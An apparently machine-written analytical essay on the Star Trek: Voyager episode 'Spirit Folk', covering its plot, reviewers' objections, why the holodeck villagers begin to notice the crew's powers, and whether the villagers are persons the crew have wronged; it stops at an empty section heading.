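# "Spirit Folk": Star Trek: Voyager's holodeck villagers who notice their visitors' powers

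## The holodeck, the village and the story of the episode

"Spirit Folk" is an episode of *Star Trek: Voyager*, an American science fiction television series that ran from 1995 to 2001. Bryan Fuller wrote it, David Livingston directed it, and the UPN network first broadcast it on 23 February 2000, in the show's sixth season. It is a comedy about an Irish village at the start of the twentieth century whose people begin to suspect that their regular visitors are fairies. The village is a computer simulation, and the visitors are the crew of a starship who go there to relax. The villagers' explanation is wrong, but they are right that the visitors can change the weather, mend a car by speaking to the air and turn a woman into a cow.

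### Voyager and its holodecks

Voyager is a ship of the United Federation of Planets, an alliance that includes Earth in Star Trek's twenty-fourth century. In the first episode an alien drags the ship to the far side of the galaxy, and the journey home will take more than seventy years unless the crew find a short cut. They have no home port and few chances of leave, so they depend on one another and the ship's entertainment for company. Kathryn Janeway is the captain. Tom Paris, the pilot, writes holodeck programs as a hobby, usually accompanied by his friend Harry Kim, a junior officer. Paris's girlfriend, B'Elanna Torres, is the chief engineer and is responsible for keeping the machinery working.

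A holodeck is a room that simulates places and people solid enough to touch. The simulated things in it are called holograms. Outside Star Trek, a hologram is usually a picture with depth, but the holodeck's computer adds force fields to the light, so Kim can win an arm-wrestling contest in a simulated pub. A program is the software for one setting and its characters, who respond to whatever a visitor says or does. Each character has a perceptual filter, the part of its software that keeps it from noticing anything outside its story. The plot of "Spirit Folk" begins when those filters fail.

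Visitors usually control a program by speaking to the computer from anywhere inside it, and the change happens at once. They can also make changes silently with a padd, a handheld tablet. Fair Haven, the village in this episode, also has a control panel in its pub. From a control room outside the holodeck, the crew can call up a single character and rewrite it, as Janeway has done with the publican, Michael Sullivan. A spoken command can also produce an exit or end the program, which makes every simulated person and object vanish. Safety protocols stop simulated objects from injuring real people. If all this fails, the crew can still use the transporter, a machine that dissolves a person in one place and reassembles them in another, which they call beaming.

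One member of the crew, the Emergency Medical Hologram, is himself a hologram. Everyone calls him the Doctor, and he has never settled on a name. He was designed for short emergencies but has served as the ship's doctor since his human predecessor died when Voyager became lost. His colleagues have come to treat him as a person, after a struggle told in other episodes. He wears a mobile emitter, a small device that lets a hologram exist outside the holodeck. In his free time he plays Father Mulligan, the parish priest of Fair Haven, among holograms whom his colleagues switch on and off.

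### Fair Haven before "Spirit Folk"

The village first appears in "Fair Haven", which Robin Burger wrote and UPN broadcast on 12 January 2000. In it, Paris has built a coastal town with a pub, a church and a railway station. The novelist and critic Keith R.A. DeCandido (2021), in *Star Trek: Voyager Rewatch: "Fair Haven"*, cites a 2001 magazine interview in which Fuller listed the other candidates for a recurring holodeck setting: a film studio, a haunted castle, an aircraft carrier and a country-house whodunnit in the manner of Agatha Christie. DeCandido would have preferred any of them. He considers the villagers drunken, idle and philandering stock figures, and traces the type to American prejudice against Irish immigrants a century earlier.

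In that first story Voyager meets a space storm too wide to go around, and the crew have to wait three days for it to pass. Neelix, the ship's cook and morale officer, suggests leaving Fair Haven running all the time so that people can drop in when they like. Janeway agrees, and then lets Paris extend the town into the ship's second holodeck. Most holodeck stories run only during visits, but Fair Haven now continues between them. Janeway, who has begun a romance with Michael under the name Katie O'Clare, becomes frightened and stays away. Nobody has switched Michael off, so he misses her while she is gone, and his misery leads to a brawl in the pub.

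The storm then worsens, and Janeway diverts the holodeck's power to the ship's shields with no time to shut the program down properly. About nine-tenths of the program is lost, and Paris estimates that rebuilding it will take six or seven weeks. DeCandido complains that the loss makes no sense, since crews elsewhere in Star Trek store and reload their programs without trouble, and he thinks it was written in to give the ending some pathos. But it establishes that abruptly cutting the power to Fair Haven may destroy it, a rule the sequel relies on.

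"Spirit Folk" followed six weeks later, which matches Paris's estimate. The rebuilt village is again open at all hours. Paris now calls this his own open-door policy, though the idea was Neelix's. Torres objects, telling Paris that he has been running the place "around the clock" and that the whole program is "an accident waiting to happen", in dialogue quoted in the m0vie blog's *Star Trek: Voyager – Spirit Folk* (2018). She worries about the strain on the equipment that projects the holograms. Memory Alpha's *Spirit folk*, an entry in a fan-written encyclopedia of Star Trek, attributes everything that follows to continuous use.

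Viewers who knew *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine* had reason to doubt this explanation, because the program of its holographic nightclub singer, Vic Fontaine, runs day and night on cheaper equipment without malfunctioning. DeCandido's *Star Trek: Voyager Rewatch: "Spirit Folk"* (2021) raises this as its main technical objection. Some commenters there replied that a skilled author wrote Fontaine's program, whereas Paris writes his between shifts and nobody tests it. Others replied that Voyager had gone years without a proper repair yard. Either reply could explain the difference, but no commenter cited a line in the script to support one.

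### The plot

Paris drives a simulated 1904 Oldsmobile into a barrel and asks the computer to repair it. Seamus, a villager who had just been asking for drink money, sees the damage vanish and reports black magic to the pub. Milo, another regular, recalls a town that the fairies emptied. The two men follow Paris, who is following Kim on a date with Maggie O'Halloran. They see Paris turn Maggie into a cow as a prank, just as Kim kisses her. Both officers then leave for duty, and she stays a cow overnight. Seamus and Milo lead her into church, where the Doctor denies everything. He later changes her back, and she remembers it as a strange dream.

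Other villagers now tell stories about the strangers too. Michael defends the strangers, but his questions make Janeway so uneasy that she ends the program and asks Paris what is wrong. Paris and Kim call up Michael in the control room, find that his filters are down and cannot repair them. Michael realises that he is not in Fair Haven, and when he returns home, he sides with Seamus.

When Paris and Kim attempt a repair from the pub, the villagers capture them and Milo shoots the control panel. Nobody can end the program, call for an exit or beam the two men out in the ordinary way. Torres wants to cut the power. Janeway refuses because that would destroy the village, and sends in the Doctor, whom the villagers also capture and hypnotise. Michael puts on the Doctor's mobile emitter, and the crew, expecting the Doctor, beam Michael to the bridge. Janeway tells him a version of the truth. In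 DeCandido's account, she says her people are time travellers who have come back four hundred and seventy-five years. She returns with Michael to Fair Haven, where the villagers accept the explanation and free their prisoners. Torres gets the program working properly, but it can no longer run day and night.

Much of this depends on a slow crew and convenient technology. In *Spirit Folk*, a review posted on TrekToday on the day of the broadcast, Edward James Hines (2000) asks why Paris and Kim repair the program while it is running, when they had just worked on Michael outside it, and why neither of them says "Computer, end program" once the mob has them in a net. A simulated bullet also should not damage a real control panel, especially while the safety protocols are on, as they were until Milo fired. DeCandido makes the same complaint about the rifle and adds that hypnosis should not work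 on a hologram. These objections are fair. Fuller let the machinery do whatever the next scene needed, so its exact behaviour offers little support for a theory of holographic minds, and what the villagers see, remember and say offers more.

The one-sentence synopsis in TrekCore's *6.17 - Spirit Folk*, part of a fan-run episode guide, says the villagers "develop enough sentience" to accuse the crew of witchcraft. Sentience there means something close to self-awareness, a character's knowledge of itself and its situation, which for a hologram may include knowing that it is one. Philosophers more often use the word for the capacity to have experiences, such as pain or fear, which a creature could have without suspecting anything about its circumstances. Personhood is different again, because a person is a being whose interests and choices others have to respect. Star Trek often uses "sentient"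 for any of these, but a villager who notices a car mending itself has not yet given evidence of any of them.

### From "Daoine Sidhe" to a light romp

Fuller's script had the working title "Daoine Sidhe", Irish for "the people of the mounds". DeCandido, who gives the pronunciation as "deena she", guesses that the producers dropped it because everyone would mispronounce it. The mounds are Ireland's old burial mounds and earthworks. In tradition, a people live beneath them in a world alongside the human one, and can pass for human when they come out. They have powers that ordinary people lack, and stories about them often involve abduction. The tradition fits a holodeck story because Voyager's crew also look like everyone else, arrive from nowhere and vanish again, and do as they please with the place.

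Fuller put a fair amount of this lore into the villagers' mouths. Milo's lost town is called Kilmanin. The defences the villagers propose include rowan berries and red thread, a traditional charm against enchantment. They also suggest spells from old books, meant to drive the visitors back to what Seamus calls the Other World. Seamus has also read that a spirit who gives up its true name loses its hold over people. He tries this on the Doctor, who answers that he hasn't decided on a name yet.

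The episode also uses books to present two explanations for the visitors' powers, enchantment and advanced machinery. Michael gives Janeway Edmund Spenser's *The Faerie Queene* to tell her what the town is saying about her. (A reader of DeCandido's rewatch pointed out that the poem has almost nothing to do with fairies, and that Spenser was an English colonial administrator who wrote with contempt of the Irish.) Janeway gives Michael Mark Twain's *A Connecticut Yankee in King Arthur's Court*, in which a nineteenth-century American in the Middle Ages passes off his technical knowledge as magic. Her choice foreshadows the explanation she later gives. H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* also appears.

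Fuller was an executive story editor on the series that season. "Spirit Folk" is one of only two of his many Voyager scripts that Memory Alpha lists without a co-writer, along with "Mortal Coil", so its tone is as much his own as a television script allows. He told the magazine *Cinefantastique*, in remarks reproduced on the m0vie blog, that he had enjoyed writing characters who didn't have to behave like upstanding Starfleet officers. He said the cow "was a blast" and that it was a joy "to do a light, rompy romance and to get away from space anomalies".

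He was also not responding to viewers. "Fair Haven" was poorly received, and Hines wondered who had decided that it needed a sequel, though he supposed that one so soon afterwards must have been planned from the start. A comment by Christopher L. Bennett under DeCandido's article supports this, dating the final draft of "Spirit Folk" to 29 November 1999, more than six weeks before "Fair Haven" aired.

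When holograms misbehave in Star Trek, the writers can usually blame something from outside, such as an alien intrusion or a strange cloud, and the holodeck is harmless entertainment again once the crew have dealt with it. Fuller wanted to get away from anomalies, and the m0vie blog observes that he left out any outside cause and kept the whole matter inside the ship. That suits a comedy, since the crew don't have to stop and investigate an anomaly. It also makes the crew responsible for what the villagers notice, which Fuller may not have considered. Paris had made his characters a little more realistic, and the crew left the program running because they liked the village.

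## How the villagers come to notice, and what they conclude

At this stage the villagers have only Seamus's report of a single event, and he is a poor witness. He was trying to get money for a drink when he saw the car mend itself. According to DeCandido, most of the regulars at the pub don't believe him, though some admit that they find Paris and his friends odd.

The cow is harder to dismiss. Milo also sees the change, and he and Seamus can produce the animal in church. The only evidence against them is the word of their priest, the Doctor, who says he saw Maggie that morning. TV Tropes' *Star Trek Voyager S 6 E 17 Spirit Folk*, part of a fan-written catalogue of storytelling devices, records that the cow bellows angrily at this, so Maggie can apparently follow the conversation. Afterwards she remembers walking through town wearing only a bell. The m0vie blog quotes her calling it the strangest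 dream, "only I don't remember falling asleep". Maggie has better evidence of the visitors' powers than anyone else in Fair Haven, but she explains it away. To anyone who had seen the cow in church, though, her dream would support Seamus and Milo's account.

The villagers then compare stories in the pub. Kim has changed the weather. A girl fell down a well and was suddenly safe, apparently thanks to Katie O'Clare. Father Mulligan disappeared one day after church. Different people saw these things on different occasions, and every story involves the same few strangers, so it is reasonable for the villagers to look for a single cause. Michael calls it crazy talk, but his neighbours point out that he is sweet on Katie, so he is hardly impartial.

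### Michael in the control room

Michael's questions alert Janeway to the problem. "Those are questions no holodeck character should be asking," she tells Paris, and asks what he has done to the program. Paris and Kim call Michael up in the control room, expecting an inert image they can work on, but he appears in character and notices their uniforms. Kim finds the "algorithms designed to keep him oblivious to anything outside the programme's parameters", and Paris sees that they are offline. Kim makes an adjustment and says that should do it.

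The repair doesn't work, and Michael hides the fact. According to TV Tropes, he has overheard the diagnosis and understands some of the jargon because Janeway gave him a better education when she rewrote him in "Fair Haven". He pretends that the repair has worked so that the two men will keep talking in front of him. Hines also describes "a show of obliviousness" but says that it *almost* fools them, so the two accounts differ on how well the act succeeds. Back home, Michael complains of "being spirited away to God knows where".

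No other villager does anything as clever. Michael has to understand that Paris and Kim don't want him to notice things, work out how he would act if he didn't, and act that way while listening. That takes some understanding of other people's beliefs, as well as a memory for odd events. He doesn't need to know what he is to do this. He has heard two strangers discuss something in his head that stops him seeing what they do, and after a week of hearing about fairies, he could easily take that for an enchantment.

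### A broken filter, a long run and some bells and whistles

Fuller's dialogue suggests three possible causes for the villagers' awareness, which reviewers tend to conflate. Kim blames the filters. Torres has already complained about running the village around the clock. When Janeway questions Paris, he admits to adding "a few bells and whistles to make the characters more realistic", but says they were nothing too fancy.

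If Kim is right, the villagers were always able to notice what the crew did, but the filters stopped them. Christopher L. Bennett, commenting under DeCandido's rewatch, gives a good reason to design characters this way. Visitors are unpredictable, and a character who can respond only to a fixed list of actions soon becomes frustrating, as early text games were. So the designer lets the character notice and answer anything, then adds a filter to exclude certain categories, such as visitors talking about their real lives. If the filter fails, the character still works as designed, and its answers become awkward only because it is responding to things the filter should have excluded.

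Another commenter, benjamin, had assumed instead that holodeck characters ignore anything out of period by default, so that a visitor from another species can walk through a historical town without causing alarm, and that a realistic mode is an optional addition. In that case, the characters would have no hidden ability to notice such things that a broken filter could release. Kim's diagnosis supports Bennett's view, since the program wouldn't need algorithms to keep Michael oblivious if he were oblivious by default.

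The m0vie blog gives the long running time a much larger role. It compares the villagers with the robot hosts of the television series *Westworld*, who develop identities as they accumulate memories of what human guests have done to them. On this reading, Fair Haven's people ran for so long that they began to notice patterns, then to question them. But Torres was worried about worn equipment, and Memory Alpha and Hines both say that continuous use damaged the filters, not that it made the villagers more intelligent.

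Michael's memory also counts against the *Westworld* reading. Janeway ended the program in the middle of their conversation, yet he still remembers talking to her the night before. So he can accumulate experience without the program running continuously, provided that the computer saves his memories when it stops. The village also had little time to accumulate experience. Paris had to rebuild most of it after the storm, and if the broadcast dates are any guide to time aboard ship, he reopened it only recently.

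Memory matters to the plot in a more ordinary way, because the villagers in the pub could not have pooled stories they had forgotten. Some of those stories may date from before the perceptual filters failed. If so, the villagers remembered events they couldn't react to at the time, which would mean that the filters block attention but not memory. Fuller doesn't say when the girl fell down the well, so the filters may equally have been failing for some time before Seamus saw the car.

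Paris never says what the bells and whistles were. They may have made the villagers better at drawing conclusions, but Hines names them, along with constant running, as a cause of the damage to the characters' files. The one villager who can follow Kim's technical talk can do so because of Janeway's changes, and Seamus and Milo draw conclusions well enough without those changes.

The explanation that best fits the dialogue combines the three causes and doesn't require the villagers to have become more intelligent. Paris's additions and the constant use broke the filters. The villagers could already observe, remember and argue, and once the filters broke, they could do so about the crew.

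### The passer-by, the nightclub and the rifle

Hines noticed that when the Doctor restores Maggie, she shimmers into existence on the street in broad daylight, and an old man walking towards her takes no notice. If the fault affects every character, he should have been as startled as Seamus was by the car. The filters might fail at different times in different characters, which would also explain why nobody noticed Paris's spoken commands for so long. But Fuller gives no sign of having meant that, and it is at least as likely that nobody told the extra to react.

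Maggie's dream bothered a commenter called bgsu98, who asked whether holodeck characters also remember being rocks, or parts they have played in other programs. Bennett replied that the computer had kept the same character and given it a cow's appearance and behaviour, as video game makers can put a new "skin" on an existing figure. Maggie would therefore remember what happened to her within Fair Haven and nothing from any other program. His answer also fits the angry bellow in church.

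Vic Fontaine's trouble-free nightclub is a better objection. Some viewers put the difference down to Paris's hurried coding, and one added that this might also explain the villagers' design, with natural reactions and an instruction to ignore certain things added later. Blaming Paris defends the modest claim that long running can wear out a badly made filter, but not the m0vie blog's larger claim that any holodeck character will become a self-aware person if left on for long enough. Vic knows that he is a hologram from his first appearance, well before anyone arranges for him to run all the time.

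The longest argument is about the rifle. A commenter called cap-mjb points out that simulated guns in Star Trek have fired dangerous bullets since "The Big Goodbye", a 1988 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and finds it plausible that the safety protocols protect people but not objects. Another viewer recalls simulated artillery blowing a hole in Voyager itself during an earlier story set in the Second World War. Bennett thinks the convention is absurd, because nobody can see a bullet in flight and so the computer has no reason to create one. Bennett suggests it could simulate the shot and the damage separately, as special-effects crews do.

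Bennett is right about how a sensible person would build a holodeck, but as cap-mjb says, Star Trek's writers have never built one that way. Their dispute affects the hostage plot much more than the villagers' awareness, because the villagers have noticed everything important before Milo fires. Hines's complaint that Paris and Kim never end the program from under the net also mainly concerns the hostage plot. According to TV Tropes, they do at least freeze the program, which gets them out for a while.

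### How much the villagers work out

Seamus can tell that a car has mended itself just by looking. To conclude that Paris isn't an ordinary man, he has to connect the repair with the words Paris spoke. Inferring that somebody had made the street, the hills and the weather would be a much bigger step. Even then, Seamus might still think he was a real man in an artificial place, like the hero of the film *The Truman Show*, who discovers that his home town is a television set. To know that he is a program, he would have to conclude that somebody had made him too.

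The villagers notice the anomalies and conclude that the visitors are not ordinary people. They talk of an Other World and attribute the strangeness to where the visitors come from, but nobody suggests that Fair Haven itself is artificial. Someone grumbles that Paris comes and goes "as if he built the place". Paris did build it, but the speaker is only complaining about his manners.

The villagers do not discover that they are holograms, and for most of the episode they question the strangers' nature. Several summaries nonetheless credit them with self-awareness. Theme Ontology's *Spirit Folk story*, an entry in a database of fictional themes, says that a malfunction makes the characters "self-aware" and that they come to question their reality. TV Tropes also says that the protocols, before they broke, had kept the characters from becoming self-aware. This is true in a limited sense, since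 Michael knows that he has been somewhere strange and Maggie knows that something odd happened to her.

Other holodeck characters have gone further. In "The Big Goodbye", Captain Picard of the *Enterprise* plays a private detective, and his policeman friend McNary learns enough to ask whether his world will still exist when Picard leaves, and whether his wife and children will be waiting at home. He has at least begun to wonder what he is if his world depends on Picard's visit. Nobody in Fair Haven asks Janeway such questions.

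Moriarty, Sherlock Holmes's enemy, learns even more about his own nature in "Elementary, Dear Data" (1988). An *Enterprise* engineer asks the computer for an opponent capable of defeating Data, the ship's android officer, who is playing Holmes. The computer produces a Moriarty who notices the controls, learns to use them, discovers that he is a simulated character and wants to leave. His case supports the idea that a request for a more capable character can produce a more aware one, so Paris's bells and whistles may have contributed to the villagers' awareness. But Moriarty becomes aware within a single story, so his case doesn't support the theory that awareness comes from running a program for months.

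Vic's creator programmed him to know that he is a hologram, so he can talk about it without a filter breaking first. By that measure, Vic has far more self-knowledge than Michael, although Michael did more detective work to reach his suspicions.

In the earlier Voyager episode "Concerning Flight" (1997), a simulated Leonardo da Vinci also leaves the holodeck but learns little from it. He finds himself on an alien planet and decides he must be in America. Michael also thinks of America when he first appears on Voyager's bridge. He says he had a cousin who went there and saw some strange things, "but nothing like this".

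### Why spirits are a reasonable guess

The villagers know about cars and railways, and they can look at a car's parts. But when Paris has his car repaired, he speaks to the air and uses no visible machinery. The padd that changes Maggie must look equally mysterious, if Seamus and Milo can see it from their hiding place. The village already has stories about human-looking beings who change shape, vanish and carry people off. Spirits like these would explain the car, the cow, the weather and the missing priest, while Seamus's drinking could explain at most one of them.

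TV Tropes lists this under Arthur C. Clarke's third law, that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. The m0vie blog adds that visitors to the holodeck really do change the world by saying the right words. Seamus thinks incantations are "more lethal to spirit folk than any weapons forged by man". He is right that speech has power in Fair Haven, but he doesn't know the commands, and the computer presumably wouldn't accept them from him anyway.

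He is not as good at learning from failure. When the banishing spells don't work and Michael disappears, the villagers begin to gather kindling. They could have taken the failure as evidence that their captives weren't spirits, or at least that the old books were unreliable. Wells had published *The Time Machine* in 1895, so a well-read villager could also have considered visitors from the future, though that would have sounded eccentric in Sullivan's pub, where fairies were the familiar explanation.

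### What Janeway tells them

Chakotay, Voyager's first officer, suggests that if the crew can't repair Michael, Janeway should tell him the truth. She thinks it would be hard to explain that she is a starship captain and he is a 300-deciwatt (30-watt) hologram. Once Michael is aboard, she tells him part of the truth. He learns that she commands a ship, and in its corridors he recognises crew members as his customers. She uses *The Time Machine* to suggest how people like her could have come to a village like his.

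Memory Alpha dates the story to 2376, so a journey of 475 years would make it 1901 in Fair Haven, three years too early for Paris's Oldsmobile, but none of the villagers works this out. According to DeCandido, Janeway and Michael then persuade the others that the visitors use advanced technology from the future, not magic.

The m0vie blog gives a different ending, in which the villagers accept "their nature as fictional creation". That would mean they had learned that Fair Haven is artificial and that they are programs, and had taken it remarkably calmly, but the blog quotes no line in which anyone tells them so. TV Tropes states explicitly that Janeway tells a half-truth and lets them go on thinking they are real. The specific details in DeCandido's account all agree with that, including the number of years. Michael's remark to Janeway that "you're the captain of a starship, I'm a barkeep"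 fits too, because he sees a difference of rank between them. She answers that people from different worlds can still care for each other.

Michael may suspect more than he says. He has heard Paris and Kim discussing the algorithms in his head, which time travel doesn't explain, and he has shown that he can keep quiet about what he knows. But the story the villagers accept corrects their beliefs only about the visitors, and they never learn that somebody built them and their village.

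Hines thought Michael's visit to the ship was a weak imitation of a scene in "Who Watches the Watchers", a 1989 episode of *The Next Generation*. In that episode, a pre-industrial people called the Mintakans glimpse Federation technology and conclude that Picard is a god. He brings their leader, Nuria, aboard the *Enterprise* and asks her to imagine how her own bow and hut would look to her cave-dwelling ancestors. She accepts that he isn't a god only when she watches one of his people die in the ship's hospital and sees that he can't prevent it.

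Hines was comparing the quality of the scenes, but the situations also differ. Picard has hidden his people from the Mintakans, but he didn't make their planet, so he can answer Nuria's questions truthfully. Janeway borrows his explanation for a village her pilot created, and to make it fit she has to pretend Fair Haven is a real place in the past.

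## Whether the villagers are persons and whether the crew wronged them

Janeway lets the villagers go on believing that they are real people in the real past. If they are only software, that is no worse than keeping up a story for the sake of the game. If they are persons, she has deceived them about what they are, and the crew have done other things to them that are harder to excuse. The fullest case for calling them persons comes from the m0vie blog. The reviewer there doesn't lay the argument out in steps, but it amounts to this:

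1. The Doctor became a person because the crew left his program running.
2. Nothing else clearly separates him from other holodeck characters.
3. The people of Fair Haven have also run for a long time, and they now remember what visitors do to them and are afraid of it.
4. So the villagers are persons, or may become persons if the program keeps running.

The reviewer usually writes "self-aware" or "sentient" but draws conclusions about personhood, calling the crews of three Star Trek series slave-masters and likening Torres's plan to cut the power to mass murder. Neither charge makes sense unless the villagers' own interests count.

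### What made the Doctor a person

The crew did leave the Doctor running, since they had no other physician. But in those years he also treated patients, quarrelled with his colleagues and took up interests outside medicine, any of which might have mattered more than how long he ran. Running time alone doesn't seem to be enough, since the simulated barrels in Fair Haven have run for as long as Michael has and nobody worries that they are persons.

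The blog half allows for this, because elsewhere it mentions time and experience together. It also cites machine learning, in which a program repeats a task until it finds the best way to do it, and suggests that a character who plays a person for long enough may become one. But practice at acting like a person would first produce a better actor. Star Trek also doesn't treat a long running time as necessary, since Moriarty and Vic didn't need one. If running time does matter, the Doctor has had more than five years of it, and the rebuilt village perhaps a few weeks.

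Redshirts Always Die's *The Moral Case Against The Holodeck* (2017) gives a less flattering explanation of the Doctor's standing: the crew got to know him and liked him. The same goes for Vic, whose program stays on because Benjamin Sisko, commander of Deep Space Nine, ordered it. Sisko is gone by the end of that series, and the article raises the question of whether the people he left behind would switch Vic off. It also suggests comparing the way Picard talks to Moriarty with the way he defends Data in "The Measure of a Man", an episode about whether the android is Starfleet's property.

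This would help the blog's case if the crew had only affection to go on, but people usually find out what somebody is by spending time with him. The Doctor's colleagues changed their minds about him after working beside him, and they may have been biased or may have noticed something. The same is true of Janeway, who has spent a good deal of time with Michael and likes him very much.

Jamahl Epsicokhan (2000) applied a different standard in *Jammer's Review*, writing in January, after "Fair Haven" and a month before the sequel. He would not assume that a hologram was a real person unless it had taken part in social life over a long period and somebody had created it, or let it grow, as an artificial life form. The Doctor and Vic meet this standard, but he considered the average holodeck character "an elaborate computer simulation". He was wary of assuming more because that would require deciding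 where sentience begins, and he doubted that any one story would take on the consequences.

It is sensible to assume that a hologram is not a person until it has grown, since visitors then don't have to treat every simulated waiter as a colleague. The rule is less convincing as an account of what a person is, because the crew could keep any hologram from becoming one by never letting it grow. They already switch most programs off after a few hours, so most characters never get the chance. A man whose family had locked him in a cellar all his life would still be a person, even though he would not have had much chance to grow either.

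The villagers are a borderline case of personhood. They take part in the crew's social life, and their lives continue between visits. But Paris wanted realistic company, not a new form of life, and he gave them filters to limit what they could notice.

The Doctor's program may also be better than theirs. A commenter under the m0vie blog's review of "Fair Haven" assumes that he has an advanced artificial intelligence behind him. *Voyager* drew a similar distinction later in 2000, in "Flesh and Blood", where some holograms can learn and others are what Epsicokhan's *Jammer's Review* of that episode (2000) calls "non-sentient drones". Nobody in "Spirit Folk" says which kind the villagers are. The blog is right that the series had never explained what made the Doctor different, but that doesn't show there was no difference.

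### Whether a frightened villager is afraid

The villagers certainly remember things. It is harder to establish whether they feel anything, and this matters more, because a being that can suffer has a stake in how others treat it. The villagers collect charms and rifles and talk of abduction, and the m0vie blog says that Michael's trip to the control room "must have been terrifying". But holodeck characters are made to respond convincingly, so a villager who believed that fairies had come for his neighbours would behave like this whether or not he felt anything.

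A reader of that review recommended "Of Holograms and Ethics", a video by the critic SF Debris, for a kinder view of the crew. The reviewer replied by citing the scene in which McNary asks Picard whether McNary's world will still exist when Picard leaves. The reviewer argued that no programmer can have written that question on purpose, because nobody designing an evening's detective adventure would want to leave the player wondering whether he had just killed his friend. The reviewer thought it more likely that the designers had made something self-aware through carelessness.

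This rules out the idea that McNary was reciting a line. It doesn't follow that he was frightened, because holodeck characters improvise, and an improvising program can produce a sad question that nobody planned or feels. The same doubt applies to Michael's drinking in "Fair Haven". After Janeway leaves him, he broods over a pint, although Paris had programmed him not to drink. Neelix blames a glitch, while on the blog's reading Michael is heartbroken. He may be, but a storytelling computer would also be likely to make a jilted publican drink.

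People who talk to characters played by language models, programs that continue a text based on the writing they have learned from, face the same difficulty. In Network47's *Computer, Delete Program* (2023), a blogger describes being cruel to such a character in a story, then telling it that it was a digital creation whose world would end when the program stopped. The character answered that it was scared and was curious about the world outside. The exchange upset the blogger, who later decided that a scared but curious reply made sense at that point in the story, and that holodeck characters probably work similarly. This explains the reply but not whether a system that produces it could have interests, or whose interests they would be, since one model can play many characters. A contributor to a Straight Dope message board thread about "Fair Haven" made a similar point about Star Trek, arguing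 that the main computer runs the holodeck, so if anything there is sentient, it is the *Enterprise*.

Michael's performance for Paris and Kim is better evidence of personhood than any villager's fright. A character who existed only to amuse visitors would have no reason to deceive them, and Michael learned something he wanted to know by doing so. He seems to have aims of his own. But a chess program also has aims, in a sense, and presumably doesn't mind losing, so having aims may not show that Michael cares what happens to him.

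The same message board thread contains a more general objection, that viewers should accept whatever premises an episode sets out. If the story treats its holograms as sentient, viewers can judge the crew accordingly, and if it doesn't, the criticism is unfair. This is hard to apply to "Spirit Folk" because Fuller's script is inconsistent. It treats the villagers as sentient when Janeway negotiates with Michael as one leader with another, but not when Paris leaves Maggie in a field.

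It is therefore unproven that the villagers are persons, but the possibility is enough to raise a moral problem for the crew. They had worked with the Doctor for years and knew that a hologram could turn out to be a person. They still have no way of telling when that happens, a complaint made in the blog. The crew need not treat every simulated character as a person, but they should at least avoid doing things to him that would be terrible if he turned out to be one, particularly when avoiding them takes almost no effort.

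### Janeway's changes to Michael

Janeway rewrote Michael in "Fair Haven", before any of the villagers had noticed anything odd. Women at Warp's *Love on the Holodeck* lists her changes. She gave him the education of a third-year student at nineteenth-century Trinity College, and made him more outspoken, more confident and "more curious about the world around him". She made him taller and altered his facial hair, then said, "Delete the wife." Because she had asked for his curiosity, she had little reason to complain about his questions in "Spirit Folk".

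*Janeway, Fair Haven and the Romantic Making of A Heroine*, an admiring essay on the official Star Trek site, quotes Janeway's joke about changing Michael's program: "Girl meets boy, girl modifies boy's subroutines". It also describes her crisis of conscience afterward, both over loving a hologram and over having changed him out of a need to be in command of everything. The Doctor tries to reassure her by observing that humans usually try to change the people they fall in love with. But a man whose partner wants him to read more poetry can refuse or leave, and Michael had no such chance because Janeway never asked him.

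The m0vie blog sees nothing wrong with any of this if Michael is a piece of technology, and compares it to adjusting a sex toy. If he is self-aware, the blog calls the treatment "hugely problematic". According to a reader there, SF Debris argued that if Michael were a real person, Janeway would be a murderer for erasing his wife. SF Debris meant this as a reason to stop discussing Michael's feelings and attend to Janeway's, which are certainly real. But a viewer who already suspects that Michael is a person could accept the same reasoning and conclude that Janeway is a murderer. Her best defense is that neither Michael nor his wife had yet given her any reason to suspect they were people.

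At the end of "Fair Haven", Janeway orders the computer to deny her access to Michael's behavioural subroutines, according to TrekCore's *Fair Haven Synopsis*. Although this looks like respect for his independence, she may have done it for her own benefit, since Epsicokhan thought that her power to perfect him was a large part of why the romance felt phoney to her. The order doesn't undo her earlier changes or bring back his wife, and it doesn't stop Paris and Kim from opening up his program in the sequel. According to Women at Warp, Janeway's alterations doomed the relationship from the start because Michael had to live up to the partner in her head. Even after giving up the power to edit him, she can still switch him off, and she does so in the middle of a conversation in "Spirit Folk".

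### Maggie's night as a cow

Paris used Maggie to embarrass Kim and didn't set out to hurt her. The m0vie blog says that neither man gives her a second thought when they are called back to duty. That is unfair to Kim, who asks, "What about Maggie?" Paris tells him she'll be fine and adds, "Let her graze."

If Maggie has no experiences, Paris's prank was only a joke at Kim's expense. If she does, Paris turned her into a cow without her consent and left her that way overnight, and she spent the next morning on display in church. He could have restored her with one command to the computer before he left.

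The blog compares Maggie's "strangest dream" to *Westworld*, where engineers give the robot hosts the idea of nightmares so that a host who remembers a guest's attack will take it for a bad dream. It also compares *Westworld* to the scene where Paris and Kim examine Michael and talk about him as though he weren't there. In both stories, visitors may do what they like to the inhabitants, and the designers make sure the inhabitants won't notice or won't mind. Nobody in Fair Haven suffers anything comparable to the hosts' treatment, though, and Kim only wants to hold hands and be kissed.

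### Torres and Janeway on cutting the power

Torres argues for cutting the power to the holodeck because the crew can reprogram Michael but not Paris and Kim, according to TrekCore's episode guide. Janeway answers that the villagers "may not be real, but our feelings toward them are".

Hines sided with Torres. He accepted that the feelings were real and that the crew needed some diversion on a long journey, but he thought none of this mattered once crew members were in danger. He pointed out that Janeway had shared that view in "Fair Haven", when she took the holodeck's power to save the ship. But the two emergencies differ somewhat. The storm would have destroyed Voyager and the holodeck with it, so Janeway could not have saved the village by leaving its power on. When the villagers take hostages, she can and does try something else first.

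Janeway's defence protects the villagers for what they mean to the crew, as people protect a family photograph. It protects Michael because she loves him, but it would not have protected his wife, whom nobody aboard was fond of. The whole village would lose its protection as soon as the crew lost interest in it.

The defence is also too weak to support Janeway's decision. If the village matters only because the crew are attached to it, she is risking two officers for sentimental reasons, and Torres is right. Her decision is much easier to justify if the villagers have some claim of their own, but she stops short of saying so.

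Torres's argument also has a gap. The crew could write another Michael, but he might not be the same man. Paris had already rebuilt most of the village once. DeCandido found it odd that the Michael of "Spirit Folk" has no idea how much Janeway loves epic poetry, when their first conversation after she rewrote him was about poetry. This is probably a slip in the script, but it is also what one would expect if Paris had rebuilt Michael with some of his memories missing.

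### The village in "Shadowplay"

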